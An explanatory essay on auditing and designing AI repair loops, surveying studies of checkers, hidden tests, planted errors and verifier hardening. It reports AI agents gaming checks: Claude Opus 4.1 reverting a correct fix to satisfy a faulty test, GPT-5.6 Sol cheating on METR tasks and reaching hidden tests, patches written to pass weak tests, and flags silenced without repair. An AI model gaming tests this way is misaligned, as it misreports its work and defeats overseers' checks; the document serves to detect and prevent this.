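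The studies also measured different things. A judge that read the SQL database's code might well call it an honest attempt, and would probably be right, but the database would still fail two thirds of the hidden tests. Reading an agent's code can show whether it cheated, but finding out whether the program works requires running it on the cases that matter.

Detecting cheating by reading the code also gets harder as programs grow. When *ImpossibleBench* tried two Claude models as judges, they caught 86% to 89% of the cheating on competition problems but only 42% to 65% in real projects. In one missed case, Claude Opus 4.1 wrote the correct fix, then reversed it to satisfy the faulty test, and the judge accepted its justification of "backward compatibility". Gabor and colleagues expect the same difficulty with larger programs, and the programs in SpecBench are far larger than a competition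 answer.

### How to score an agent that cheats

In June, METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, had to work out how capable OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol was after catching it cheating on some tasks. METR measures a model's *50% time horizon*, the task length, measured by how long a skilled human would take, at which the model succeeds half the time. It defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using forbidden strategies instead of solving the task. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same agent set-up.

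| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Failures, METR's standard method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Successes | over 270 hours | none given |

Each treatment has its own bias. Counting an attempt as a failure assumes that the model couldn't have solved the task honestly, which isn't always true. In *EvilGenie*, the Gemini program that came with an altered test script turned out to be correct. Counting such an attempt as a success credits the model with work it didn't do. Leaving such attempts out removed all the data for several of the long tasks that the estimate most depends on. The upper end of that interval, 11,400 hours, is more than five years of full-time work.

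METR considers none of the three figures robust. It concluded from other benchmarks and the general trend that the model's abilities in software and research were not far beyond those of its best competitors. OpenAI provided some of those benchmark scores and had to approve the post, but METR says this review did not change its conclusions.

METR reports that in some attempts the model had obtained information about a task's hidden tests. An agent that can run code in the test environment may be able to find these tests. If it does, they are no longer an independent measure. Its hidden score rises along with its visible one, and a study like SpecBench would record a small gap between the two.

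In November 2026, METR released a new version of its time horizon measure with much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Longer tasks let METR measure longer time horizons, but if a model cheats on many of them, its estimate will still depend on how METR scores the attempts where it cheated.

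## How to measure whether a repair pass removed defects

Measuring the gap between visible and hidden tests requires a second test suite, which most people who run a repair loop don't have. They can still estimate what a pass did by having someone read a few hundred randomly chosen flags and passages.

### The audit in order

1. Write down what counts as a defect before looking at any results.
2. Save the version from before the pass, together with the checker's full report, and run the checker a second time on that unchanged version.
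3. After the pass, list the flags that disappeared, draw a random sample of them, and compare the two versions to label each flag as removed, silenced or a false alarm.
4. Draw a random sample of passages that have no flag, and give them to a reader who doesn't know what the checker reported or which version they come from. The reader looks for defects that the checker missed or the pass introduced.
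5. Report the fall in flags next to the estimated fall in defects, with an interval for each estimate.

The second run in step 2 serves the same purpose as re-scoring unedited research papers. If a flag disappears from a text that nobody changed, the cause is noise in the checker.

Step 1 matters because changing the definition can change the result as much as a repair pass does. Venkat and Anjali (2026), in *Does a Governed Confidence Score Know When a Text-to-SQL Answer Is Right?*, audited the confidence score that a commercial system attaches to the answers it writes from databases. A language model labelled the answers as right or wrong. When Venkat and Anjali had to rebuild the model's instructions and relabel the same answers, measured accuracy rose from 72.9% to 82.6%. The definition should settle awkward cases in advance, such as a false date that the repairer deletes or a recommendation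 that it weakens.

Step 3 needs a fourth label for unclear cases. For *Detecting False Alarms from Automatic Static Analysis Tools* (2022), two researchers independently read 1,357 warnings that had disappeared from Java projects over the years. They concluded that developers had acted on 660 of them (49%) and that 176 (13%) were false alarms. They couldn't classify the other 520 or so (38%), for example because a programmer had rewritten the code for another purpose. Leaving out the unclear cases would raise the share that developers had acted on from 49% to 79%, so an audit should always report the number of unclear cases. A single repair pass should leave fewer of them, because it changes less code than years of development.

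Deleted text is also worth recording separately. *Tracking the Evolution of Static Code Warnings* (2022) distinguishes warnings that a developer fixed from warnings that disappeared with the surrounding code.

### A worked audit

Suppose a batch contains 25 documents, each like the invented one in which a pass cut the flags from 80 to 8 and the defects from 100 to 73. Each document has 400 passages, with at most one defect and one flag per passage. Across the batch, the pass cuts the flags from 2,000 to 200. The auditor doesn't know the true number of defects, and labels 100 of the 1,800 flags that disappeared.

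| Label | In the sample of 100 | Estimate for all 1,800 | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removed | 42 | 756 | 580 to 941 |
| Silenced | 33 | 594 | 431 to 776 |
| False alarm, text still correct | 21 | 378 | 243 to 545 |
| False alarm, text now wrong | 4 | 72 | 20 to 179 |

The true numbers are 750, 600, 375 and 75, so the sample estimates are close. The auditor can report that flags fell by 1,800 and defects by about 756 − 72 = 684. The intervals are wide, but even the upper end of the first, 941, is only about half of 1,800.

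Next, the reader checks 100 of the 9,800 passages that have no flag after the pass. If the reader finds a defect in 17 of them, the estimate for all 9,800 is 1,666 defects, with an interval from about 1,000 to 2,530. The auditor can check all 200 remaining flags. If 150 are real, the estimated total is 1,816 defects, and the checker's recall on the revised documents is about 150/1,816, or 8%.

*Auditing the Judge* (2026) gives a formula that links the two figures:

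share of unflagged passages with a defect = d × (1 − R) / (1 − b)

where d is the share of all passages that have a defect, R is the recall and b is the share of passages with a flag. Using the batch's true values, this is 0.1825 × 0.918 / 0.98, or about 17%. Once d and b are known, recall and the remaining error rate are the same count in two forms, so a report that gives both has only one piece of evidence.

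A sample like this will probably miss the introduced defects, because 75 among 9,800 passages is less than one in a hundred. It makes sense to read a larger share of the passages that the repairer edited. *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026) recommends random samples with known probabilities, which let the auditor correct for the uneven sampling. If the auditor reads one in 10 of the edited passages and one in 100 of the others, each defect found in an edited passage counts as 10 and each defect found elsewhere counts as 100. The unedited passages still matter because an edit on page 2 can contradict an untouched sentence on page 9.

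The same paper warns that a judge's error rates can depend on the work it evaluates, so they don't automatically carry over from one agent to another. An auditor shouldn't reuse recall measured on fresh drafts when evaluating repaired ones.

### What zero misses in a hundred means

If a fraction p of the unflagged passages has a defect, the chance of drawing 100 clean ones is

(1 − p)¹⁰⁰

If a fraction p of passages contain a defect, the chance of finding none in a random sample of 100 is (1 − p)^100, which falls below 2.5% once p exceeds 3.6%. A reader who finds no defects in 100 passages can therefore say with 95% confidence that the rate is between 0 and 3.6%, or up to about 355 defective passages in the batch of 9,800. Finding 3 defective passages gives an interval from 0.6% to 8.5%, or from about 60 to 835. The reader would need to check about 3,700 passages without finding a defect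 to claim a rate below one in a thousand at the same confidence.

These exact intervals assume that the passages are independent draws. Four passages from each of 25 documents usually give less information than one passage from each of 100 documents, because an author who gets a fact wrong tends to repeat the error. Venkat and Anjali had this problem with questions about the same database, so they also computed intervals that treat each database as one unit.

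### Planting known errors

Reading random passages is slow when defects are rare. An alternative is to plant known errors in a copy of the work and count how many the checker reports. If it reports 60 of 80 planted errors, its recall on errors of that kind is about 75%.

When testing a checker with planted errors, evaluators also have to run it on the unaltered text. Venkat and Anjali planted eight kinds of error, 60 of each, in correct answers. For four kinds, such as a query to a table that doesn't exist, a fixed rule caught every case. For the other four, where detection depended on a language-model judge, the system withheld 70% to 90% of the altered answers. But it had withheld 33% to 42% of the same answers before the alteration, so part of the 70% to 90% is not due to the planted errors.

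The system did much worse on the model's own mistakes than on planted errors. It withheld 43.7% of the model's wrong answers and 35.7% of its right ones, so it could barely tell them apart. Testing it only on planted errors would have made it look like a good checker.

*RTLReviewBench* (Mahmud, 2026) made a cleaner comparison by holding the design constant. Twelve language models reviewed descriptions of electronic circuits. For 42 circuits, they reviewed one version with a real bug that a language model had made and another with a planted bug, such as a swapped operator. In total, they missed 28 of 504 real bugs and 9 of 504 planted ones. *Beyond Imitation* (2026) found the same pattern in research papers, where every review system it tested did worse on real mistakes than on planted contradictions.

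One likely reason is that a planted error usually leaves the evidence against it in place. *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (2026) changed "a 2.25× speed-up" to 2.5× in one part of a paper but left 2.25 in the results. A natural error often comes with no such evidence. In an illustrative case from Venkat and Anjali, someone asks how many sites in a state hold a certain chemical. The query counts the rows whose location column names the state and returns 2. The true answer is 213, but the query misses most of the sites because the organisation stopped filling in that column years ago. Nothing in the query, the table or the written answer contradicts anything else.

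Planted errors can be about as hard to detect as real ones. *Towards Practical Benchmarking of Data Cleaning Techniques* (2025) used a language model to generate errors for tables of data, and three detection programs scored about the same on those as on real errors. The difficulty also depends on which model plants the errors. In *FLAWS* (2025), errors that GPT-5 inserted into research papers were generally harder to find than those from Gemini 2.5 Pro, though some of the insertions may not have been errors.

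It seems best to report the detection rate for each type of planted error, since an average would hide differences between types, and to treat the overall rate as optimistic. In *No Value Is Better Than a Wrong Value* (2026), checks on artificial materials data found every unit or scale error but only 78% of copied errors, and the errors they missed were mostly plausible values.

### Errors followed through four stages

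Singh and Pawar (2026), in *The Hallucination Snowball*, planted errors at the start of a writing process and followed them to the end. Four agents worked in sequence, all running GPT-4o-mini, an old and small model:

1. The researcher extracted figures from company filings.
2. The analyst computed changes and ratios from the researcher's output.
3. The writer turned the analysis into 300 to 500 words of prose.
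4. The reviewer checked the prose for internal consistency, without access to the filings.

After the first stage, a program altered 346 figures across 140 questions, shifting amounts by 15% to 40% and percentages by 3 to 12 points. GPT-4o, acting as a judge without access to the sources, then looked for the errors in the output of every stage, as did a program that compared numbers with the correct ones.

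| Output of | Judge | Number matcher | Either |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researcher | 72.0% | 91.9% | 97.7% |
| Analyst | 60.4% | 73.1% | 84.4% |
| Writer | 53.2% | 65.0% | 76.3% |
| Reviewer | 50.9% | 67.1% | 76.3% |

At the end, neither instrument detected 82 of the 346 errors, or 23.7%.

Singh and Pawar illustrate the mechanism with Boeing's cost of goods sold, which an error changes from $63.1 billion to $71.2 billion. The analyst calculates that costs rose by 8.3%. The writer reports "significant cost headwinds" and blames supply chains. The reviewer finds the reasoning sound. At the first stage, a checker only had to look up one number. By the third, it has to work out which two figures the 8.3% came from, and the explanation about supply chains makes the claim sound more credible. (The shift in this example is about 13%, so it is smaller than any amount in the experiment. Singh and Pawar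 didn't test shifts below 5%, which would presumably be harder still to notice.)

Each agent was doing its assigned job on the text it received. None was trying to get past a detector, and no loop kept the edits that cleared flags. A repair pass that rewrites heavily could lower a checker's recall in the same way, including for defects the pass was not meant to repair.

The size of the effect is less certain than it appears in the table. An error that neither instrument detects may still be in the text, or it may be gone because the writer left that figure out. Singh and Pawar describe the 82 errors as surviving undetected, but their counts don't separate the two cases. In a different run, with Gemini 2.5 Flash as the agents and no checks, only 60.7% of the planted errors survived to the end.

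The table limits this objection. If the detections at the last stage were all correct, at least 76.3% of the errors were still present in some form. The judge found 50.9%, so it caught at most 50.9/76.3, or 67%, of the errors that were there. That is below the 72.0% at the first stage, and the drop in its detection rate could be anywhere from 5 to 21 points.

The paper also states that every error was detectable at the first stage, but its own table gives 97.7%. The data show that every error was detected at one or more of the four stages.

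In a further experiment, 16.2% of errors survived when numbers were checked after every stage, compared with 58.4% when they were checked only at the end. The comparison is uneven because the early checks passed corrections to the next agent, while the final check could only report what it found. Even the early checks often removed an error without repairing the report. In 87 of 266 catches, the wrong figure disappeared but the right one never replaced it.

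One way to audit a repair pass is to plant errors in the text beforehand and track each one through the pass. Someone then has to check the final text for each error by hand, because the checker may stop flagging an error that is still there.

### Estimating the total from two checkers

Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by marking some, releasing them, and counting the marked fish in the next catch. According to *Capture recapture in software inspections after 10 years research*, researchers first applied this method to software inspections in 1992 to estimate how many faults the inspectors had missed.

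Suppose one checker finds 40 defects, another finds 30, and 20 are on both lists. The second checker found 20 of the first one's 40, so its recall seems to be 50%. If its 30 defects are half of the total, the total is 60. In general,

N = (n₁ × n₂) / m

where n₁ and n₂ are the numbers that each checker found and m is the number that both found. The two lists contain 40 + 30 − 20 = 50 different defects, so about 10 remain. (The lists have to be free of false alarms first. A false alarm that only one checker raises increases n₁ or n₂ but not m, which inflates the estimate.)

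The method assumes that the checkers find defects independently of each other, as *Estimating the number of undetected software errors via the correlated capture–recapture model* (2006) points out. Suppose the work has 100 defects, 40 of which neither checker can find. Among the other 60, the checkers work independently and find 40 and 30, with 20 in common. The formula still gives 60, because it estimates only the defects that at least one checker could find.

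The estimate can be too low even if the checkers share no complete blind spot. Suppose there are 100 defects, and each checker finds 70% of the 50 easy ones and 10% of the 50 hard ones. Each list then has 40 defects, the expected overlap is 25, and the estimate is 40 × 40 / 25 = 64.

Two language models are a particularly bad pair for this purpose. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) had models choose the better of two answers. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were each right 91% to 93% of the time, but they made the same mistakes 7.7 times as often as independent judges would.

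Applying that figure to defects is only an illustration, but it shows how badly the estimate can fail. If two checkers each miss 8% of 1,000 defects, each finds 920. Independent checkers would both miss about 6 of the same defects. At 7.7 times that rate, they both miss 49, so together they find 951, and 889 are on both lists. The estimated total is 920 × 920 / 889, or about 952, so the audit would conclude that one defect remains when there are 49.

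Choosing a checker from another company may not help much. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models from the same developer made more similar errors, but among Hossain and colleagues' strongest judges the correlation was about 0.4 whether or not they shared a provider. The correlation between a strong model and a small open one was only 0.07, but the small models were wrong about a third of the time. Even a different kind of judge can make the same errors. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) tested three language models on 84 cases that a cheaper type of model had confidently gotten wrong. They repeated the error in 218 of 252 verdicts, compared with about 121 expected.

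Adding checkers improves the estimate if they are different enough. *Quantitative evaluation of capture-recapture models to control software inspections* reports that with fewer than four human inspectors, no version of capture-recapture was accurate enough and the estimates were substantially too low. An estimate from two similar checkers is therefore best read as a minimum. Two specialised checkers can make the estimate too high. A spelling checker and a fact-checker, for example, may have no findings in common, in which case the formula divides by zero.

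### Giving the checker work it ought to reject

A checker can also be tested directly on work whose quality is already known. In *Expediting data extraction using a large language model* (2025), researchers put deliberate mistakes into a table of data from published documents, then gave the table to a model. The model confirmed nine of ten wrong publication dates. It also missed that two columns had been swapped, and cited page numbers to support the misplaced entries.

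*CUA-SWE* (Wang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) builds such tests into a set of 105 programming tasks. The checker for each task must accept a known correct repair and reject both the original faulty program and plausible but incomplete repairs. In one task, clearing a date field should remove the selected date, but typing an invalid date should leave it unchanged. A repair that removes the date in both cases fixes the reported problem but breaks the handling of invalid dates, so the checker must reject it. A separate check verifies that the agent changed only what it was allowed to change.

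The incomplete repairs are the most useful part because they resemble what a repair loop produces when it clears a finding but leaves the defect. An auditor who has already labelled passages where this happened can use them as further tests.

Existing checkers often pass defective code. Rajan (2026), in *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, had Claude Sonnet 4 write deliberately wrong patches for 49 bug-fixing tasks from SWE-bench Verified. For 14 of the tasks, at least one wrong patch passed every test. The model's first attempt passed in nine of these tasks, and a later attempt passed in the other five after the model saw why its earlier patches had failed. All 14 tasks came from two projects, so the rate may not hold for the rest of the benchmark. The paper also seems to count a patch as wrong because the model wrote it to be wrong, so a few may have been harmless.

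Rajan then compared the scores of 134 publicly submitted systems and found that, among tasks of similar difficulty, their solve rate was 14 percentage points higher on those with weak tests. The stated interval of 12 to 16 points is too narrow because it reflects the large number of systems, which all attempted the same 49 tasks. The 14 tasks with weak tests might also be easier for some other reason.

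A checker tested only on bad work can get a perfect score by rejecting everything. In Mahmud's study, GPT-4.1 missed only 1.8% of the faulty circuits but rejected 59% of the correct ones. The twelve models together made 325 false rejections and missed 59 bugs, on equal numbers of correct and faulty circuits. In a repair loop, false rejections can lead to overcompliance.

Rajan's attempt to strengthen the weak test suites had the same problem. A model wrote new tests to catch the wrong patches, and a model judge approved enough of them to declare 10 of 11 tasks repaired. When Rajan ran 8 of the approved tests on the known correct solution, 6 were invalid. One expected the function `escape` to decode text, when it is supposed to encode it. A later run applied this check to every new test first, and 65 of 105 failed. The judge had correctly identified what the invalid tests were meant to do,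 but failed to detect that they would reject correct code.

A checker's explanations need testing too, because a repairer that follows a wrong one would change something that wasn't broken. Mahmud had two models compare the explanation in each correct "buggy" verdict with the real fault, and a human checked the explanations the models marked false. Overall, 94% of the verdicts named the real fault. Llama 3.3 70B, an older open model, rejected 74% of the faulty circuits but correctly explained the fault in only 41%.

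Finally, the test cases can be wrong. Mahmud found six circuits labeled faulty that were logically equivalent to the correct ones and failed only because of quirks in the simulator. These six pairs had accounted for half of the bugs counted as missed.

### Signs that don't require an audit

Some kinds of checker-gaming leave traces that a program can count by comparing the versions before and after the repair, but each trace can also have an innocent explanation.

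| Sign | Innocent explanation | How far to trust it |
|---|---|---|
| Flags fall much faster than the substance of the text changes | One small correction fixes many flags | A good reason to audit, but no proof |
| Content shrinks | The deleted material was false or unnecessary | Strong if required content is missing, otherwise weak |
| Wording becomes vaguer | The original claimed too much | Weak without the source |
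| New suppressions appear | The warnings were false alarms | Weak as a count, but easy to check one by one |
| Edits touch only the flagged wording | The instructions said to change nothing else | Very weak alone |

An auditor can measure how much a repair pass changed a text's substance by listing the numbers, names and claims in both versions and counting how many differ. This works better than counting changed words, because a paraphrase can change nearly every word and correct nothing. If 50 flags disappear and only three claims have changed, the auditor should find out why. There may be an innocent explanation, such as a single wrong exchange rate that had produced 48 of the flags.

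How much a text shrinks is easy to measure, but it is most informative alongside a coverage score. Without a list of what the text must contain, we can't tell whether a shorter version lost required content or is simply better.

A program can check for vagueness by counting the exact figures that the repair pass replaced with words such as "around" or "several". This count doesn't show whether a replacement was right, which matters because the cardiology rewriter weakened correct claims as well as false ones.

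The number of suppressions is very weak evidence of whether a repair pass removed defects, because projects use suppressions so differently. *Detecting False Alarms from Automatic Static Analysis Tools* examined the files in which 11 Java projects list warnings to ignore. These files covered an average of 31% of the open warnings, but the share ranged from 0% in one project to 96% in two others.

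A repairer that is trying to satisfy the checker would probably edit only the flagged wording, but so would a careful one. For example, both repairs of the `ping` command change only the flagged line, and by about the same amount. Neither adds a suppression or makes the program noticeably shorter, but one of them still lets a visitor run commands on the server.

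## How to design a loop that removes defects

An audit can reveal that a repair pass cleared findings without fixing the defects, but only after it has happened. The loop's designer can make this less likely by controlling what information the repairer receives, which answers it may give, which edits the loop keeps, and when the loop stops. Researchers have rarely tested these choices separately, so the evidence is much stronger for some than for others.

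### What the repairer and the checker should know

When a flag identifies only the words that triggered the checker, the easiest way to clear it is to change those words. Suppose the museum's checker reports only that the date in the leaflet doesn't match the archive. Changing the date to "the early 1870s" clears the flag but leaves the date wrong. If the flag also includes the requirement (visitors should learn the year the bridge opened) and the evidence (an archive entry with the year 1827), the correct repair is at least as easy as the evasive one.

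Chen and Cheng (2026), in *A Design Theory for AI-Assisted Software Development*, describe a loop that returns each violation with the offending code, the rule it broke, and a pointer to the document that explains the rule. The loop instructs the model to reread that document before each repair, because otherwise it may revert to patterns from its training. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *WebWorld*, use a similar loop to repair interactive web pages. A vision model criticises a page, and a planner turns the criticism into a contract that specifies what the page should do after the repair, which browser actions will test it, and what has to keep working. The contract can't include a request like "make it more polished", because no browser test could confirm that the repair had met it.

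Neither study compares this with returning bare flags, so the case for it rests more on reasoning than on measurement. Somebody also has to write the requirements down. It seems best to share the standard and the evidence but not the detection method, which can help a repairer evade the check. For example, telling it that "the year must match the archive" helps it find the right date, but adding that "the checker looks up four-digit years" helps it avoid the lookup.

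Unlike the repairer, the checker should not see earlier drafts, earlier scores or any hint that the text is a revision, because a judge that saw the history overrated the revised college essays. But a checker with no memory can't tell whether a revision fixed the last defect it reported, and a noisy one may raise different objections every time. A separate program can solve this by keeping the list of open defects and asking a fresh checker about each requirement in turn.

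### Letting the repairer dispute a flag

A repairer that has to change something in response to every flag will damage correct work whenever the checker is wrong. This is how the cardiology rewriter turned correct claims into errors. A repairer therefore needs at least three answers: it fixed the defect, it disputes the flag, or it can't fix the defect with what it has. The third answer matters in cases like the research papers, where an editor that can't run a missing experiment might otherwise invent its results.

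*ImpossibleBench* provides the best evidence for letting the model stop and ask for a human. That option greatly reduced cheating by GPT-5 but had much less effect on Claude Opus 4.1.

The loop also has to accept a model's answer that a flagged item should stay. When the security analyser flagged a network setting that the task required, the system deleted the setting every time, so the models had little chance of keeping it.

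If a checker's finding is rightly disputed, Chen and Cheng's rule is to correct the checker, never the work. Changing correct work to satisfy a broken check copies the checker's mistake into the work. In their system, the model may draft a change to a check, but only a human can approve it.

This takes human time, but perhaps not much. The cardiology checker raised 606 refutations on the first pass, and 322 of them were not true errors. If the rewriter had disputed exactly those, a doctor would have had one dispute to settle for every six answers.

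A repairer could also dispute valid flags, just as the system that suppressed code warnings hid some valid ones. A disputed flag should therefore stay open until somebody outside the loop settles it. Otherwise, disputing flags would be the easiest way to get the number of open flags to zero.

### A check that the repairer never sees

A held-out check can catch silenced defects because the repairer had no chance to fit the work to it. But it loses some of this value each time the loop uses it, even if the repairer never reads the check, because each result influences the next version of the work.

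A calculation shows how much depends on what the check returns. Suppose it consists of 300 facts, drawn at random from everything the work has to get right. For a version written without any knowledge of the check, the chance that its score is at least 10 percentage points too high is at most

e^(−2 × 300 × 0.1²) = e^(−6) ≈ 0.25%

by a standard result called Hoeffding's inequality. Now suppose the loop may submit up to five versions:

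- If it learns only "pass" or "fail" and stops at the first pass, every earlier answer must have been "fail". The check can therefore influence when the loop stops but not what it writes, and at most five different versions can ever reach the check. The chance that any of them scores 10 points too high is at most 5 × 0.25%, or about 1.2%.
- If it carries on after a pass as well, each answer can send the next revision in one of two directions. That makes 1 + 2 + 4 + 8 + 16 = 31 possible versions, and the limit rises to about 7.7%.
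- If it learns the exact number of wrong facts, each answer has 301 possible values. The fifth version could be any of about 8 billion, and the calculation no longer guarantees anything.

Dwork, Feldman and colleagues studied this problem for data analysis in *The reusable holdout* (2015). In one simulation, the data had no real pattern, so no method could predict the labels better than chance. An analyst who repeatedly consulted an ordinary held-out set to choose variables still built a predictor that scored well above chance on that set.

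Their remedy, an algorithm called Thresholdout, sits between the analyst and the held-out data and compares the scores on the visible and held-out data. If the two roughly agree, it returns the visible score, which reveals almost nothing new about the held-out data. If they differ by more than a slightly randomised threshold, it returns the held-out score with random noise added and deducts from a fixed budget. When the budget runs out, the held-out set can no longer be used. This lets the analyst ask a very large number of questions using the same held-out set, provided that few of them expose overfitting.

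The guarantees need a large sample, and many repair loops have only a few dozen tests. For those loops, it's simpler to run the held-out check once, at the end, and replace any items whose results have reached the repairer. The check also has to be somewhere the repairer can't find it. METR reports that GPT-5.6 Sol obtained information about hidden tests in some of its attempts.

### Which edits to keep

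A loop that keeps every edit that clears a flag will also keep edits that silence defects or break something else. WebWorld keeps a repair only if it meets two conditions. The target behaviour has to fail before the repair and work afterwards, and every behaviour that earlier rounds verified has to keep working:

target(old page) = 0, target(new page) = 1, and p(new page) = 1 for every p in the verified set

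Each time a repair passes, the loop expands the verified set to include the behaviours that repair demonstrated, and later repairs may not break any behaviour in the set.

To test the rule, Wu and colleagues collected equal numbers of repairs under different acceptance rules, trained the same 9-billion-parameter model on each collection, and had the trained models write web pages. The table gives results on 400 prompts with 6,000 browser tests.

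| Training data | Overall score | Tests passed |
|---|---|---|
| None (the original model) | 42.9 | 35.1% |
| Ordinary web pages | 44.5 | 34.1% |
| Repairs accepted without browser proof | 44.9 | 31.0% |
| Repairs accepted without the preservation condition | 46.0 | 31.9% |
| Repairs accepted by the vision model alone | 48.0 | 33.4% |
| Repairs accepted by a score | 48.1 | 34.0% |
| Repairs accepted under the full rule | 49.3 | 40.6% |

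Only the full rule produced a model that passed more tests than the original. Dropping the preservation condition lowered the share of tests passed by 8.7 percentage points, almost as much as dropping the browser proof entirely (9.6). The overall score, which includes appearance and gives some tests more weight, rose under every rule. A team that looked only at that score would have seen much less difference between the rules.

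This evidence is indirect because the experiment measures models trained on the repairs, not the repaired pages. Each result also comes from a single training run, so the smaller differences could be chance. If no interaction can settle the matter, the system may also accept a visible change in the right part of the page as browser proof, instead of evidence about behaviour.

A preservation rule protects only what somebody has verified, including any mistakes that the verification missed. It can also block a good repair that has to change several things at once. But without the rule, deletion is often the easiest repair, as with the patches that removed the feature that contained the bug. *Detect-Repair-Verify for Securing LLM-Generated Code* (Cheng, 2026) uses a simple version of the rule for web applications, in which the loop reruns the failed security test and all the functional tests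 after each patch.

A loop that revises prose can check each revision against a list of facts and points that the text has to keep. If a draft gives the wrong opening date for a bridge, deleting the date would pass a check for false dates but fail a check that the text says when the bridge opened.

### When to stop

Limiting the number of rounds gives the repairer fewer chances to hide the hard defects from the checker, but it can also cut off repairs that would have worked.

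In *Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint*, Bobadilla-Suarez, Suh and Fortin (2026) measured how much later rounds achieve. They gave two Claude models up to four rounds to fix 55 real software issues and ran the project's tests after each round. Between 80% and 95% of the transitions from one round to the next left the test results unchanged.

That figure understates how much later rounds help, because it includes rounds that never took place. Once a task passed, the loop stopped and filled in the remaining rounds with a perfect score, and each of those counts as "no change". Among tasks that could still improve, Claude Sonnet improved about 42% in the second round, 36% in the third and 22% in the fourth. Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model, improved about 16%, 7% and 9%. At most 2.9% of rounds made the results worse.

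Later rounds still helped, particularly with the stronger model, but their benefit shrank. Part of the decline must come from the tasks, since the easy ones drop out first. In WebWorld, by contrast, many of the harder failures needed four to six rounds. No single limit works well for every loop, but a team can find its own by auditing a sample after each round and stopping when a typical pass no longer removes more defects than it introduces or hides from the checker.

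A loop can also stop when it gets stuck. Chen and Cheng halt theirs and hand the problem to a human if the number of violations hasn't fallen for three consecutive rounds. They freeze the specification and the software framework's version while the loop runs, so that changes to either can't lower the count.

Their rule measures progress by the number of violations, so a repairer that hides one defect per round from the checker without fixing it would never trigger the rule. The rule also needs a consistent checker. Their checks are ordinary programs that always give the same verdict on the same code, but a language-model judge's count can fall by chance, which would restart the three-round clock even though the code had not improved.

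Limiting the attempts per defect avoids both problems. Cheng allows two attempts and gives the repairer more of the surrounding code before the second, in case it lacked context. The loop should then pass any unfixed defect to a person, along with a record of what the repairer tried. This only works if the loop is allowed to finish with open defects, since a report that lists them is more useful than one that looks clean because they were hidden.

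### When the same defect keeps coming back

If twelve leaflets use the same wrong entry from a table of dates, the checker will flag all twelve. Repairing each leaflet separately gives the repairer twelve chances to clear the finding without fixing the error, and the next leaflet made from the table will still be wrong. It's better to correct the table and regenerate the affected leaflets. The same applies to a faulty instruction, such as one to round every year to the nearest decade.

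Chen and Cheng look for the cause whenever a defect gets past all their checks. If the written rules already prohibited the defect, a check is at fault. If they didn't, someone has to extend the rules or record that no check covers this kind of defect. They have also repeatedly rebuilt their system from empty directories, including after every change of model. Rebuilding is a good test of whether a correction reached the source, because a fix that exists only in the old output disappears.

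Regeneration discards good repairs along with bad text, and the new version will have new errors. The list of verified facts helps with this too, since the new version has to agree with all of them. Regenerating a whole document for one unusual mistake is rarely worth it.

Correcting a defect at its source also spreads any mistake in the correction. In *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops*, Zhong, Segal and colleagues (2026) shared corrections among the checkers of 100 programming tasks. The final checker for one task contained improvements from 13 other tasks and none of its own, so sharing saved a lot of repeated work. But one shared correction was too broad and made checkers reject legitimate programs. A model noticed this and narrowed the correction for one task, but in the next rounds the broad version from the shared collection overwrote the narrower one.

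### Attacking the checker to improve it

Besides trying to keep the repairer from exploiting the checker's blind spots, a team can look for them and close them. Zhong and colleagues automated this with three roles. An attacker tries to pass the checker without doing the task, a fixer changes the checker to reject the successful attack, and a solver attempts the task honestly. The system keeps the change only if the solver passes.

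Revising a checker to block successful attacks is itself a repair loop, in which the checker is the work being revised and the attacks are the flags. It can fail in the same way, because a checker that rejects everything blocks every attack without being any better at telling defective work from sound work.

This happened on KernelBench, a set of tasks in writing fast programs for graphics processors. To save time, the researchers replaced the solver with one fixed reference solution. The final checker blocked every attack in their tests, but it also rejected every legitimate solution. The reference solution didn't use the standard way of submitting custom code, so it kept passing after the fixer had made that method impossible. The researchers then had a model relax the checker, which then accepted 98% of Gemini 3.1 Pro's legitimate solutions and still blocked every attack. But when they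 relaxed an earlier version of the checker in the same way, the success rate of Gemini's unguided attacks rose from 0% to 61%.

With a real solver in the loop, the results were better but mixed. On 77 command-line tasks from Terminal Bench, unguided attacks by Gemini 3.1 Pro succeeded 17% of the time, down from 39%, and attacks based on published methods succeeded 39% of the time, down from 50%. The share of honest attempts that passed also fell, from 76.1% to 65.2%. In one task, the fixer had added a comparison with a reference calculation, which rejected valid solutions that calculated something slightly different.

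Zeng, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments*, a follow-up from October, largely solved this problem on Terminal Bench. They first moved the checker to a separate environment that receives only the files it needs to judge. Each change to the checker then has to pass three gates:

- Review: the change may not weaken a real check or alter what counts as completing the task.
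- Replay: every legitimate solution on file still has to pass.
- Fresh attempt: a model that has seen neither the checker nor the reference solution has to solve the task.

The gates catch different problems. In one case, a change passed the replay of all 11 known solutions, but a fresh attempt failed because the new checker no longer received a file that the attempt's solution needed. The fixer then restored the file and kept the added protection.

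The table gives the results for Claude Opus 5 on 102 tasks. A weaker model, GPT-5.6-Luna, had done the hardening.

| Checker | Honest attempts accepted | Unguided attacks accepted | Attacks with the checker's code accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 93.1% | 69.9% | 99.3% |
| Separate environment only | 94.4% | 30.1% | 96.1% |
| Hardened, with all three gates | 91.2% | 12.1% | 63.1% |
| Hardened, without the gates | 71.2% | 7.5% | 57.5% |

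Without the gates, the checker blocked slightly more attacks but rejected far more honest work. When Zeng and colleagues removed one gate at a time, only dropping replay clearly lowered the acceptance rate for honest attempts, to 87.6%. The other two gates seem to overlap in function with each other or with replay.

Repeated rounds of attack and repair also blocked more attacks than a single repair did. When the fixer made one repair after seeing up to 15 attacks, with the gates in place, 83.3% of attacks with access to the checker's code still succeeded, compared with 63.1% after up to 15 rounds of attack and repair.

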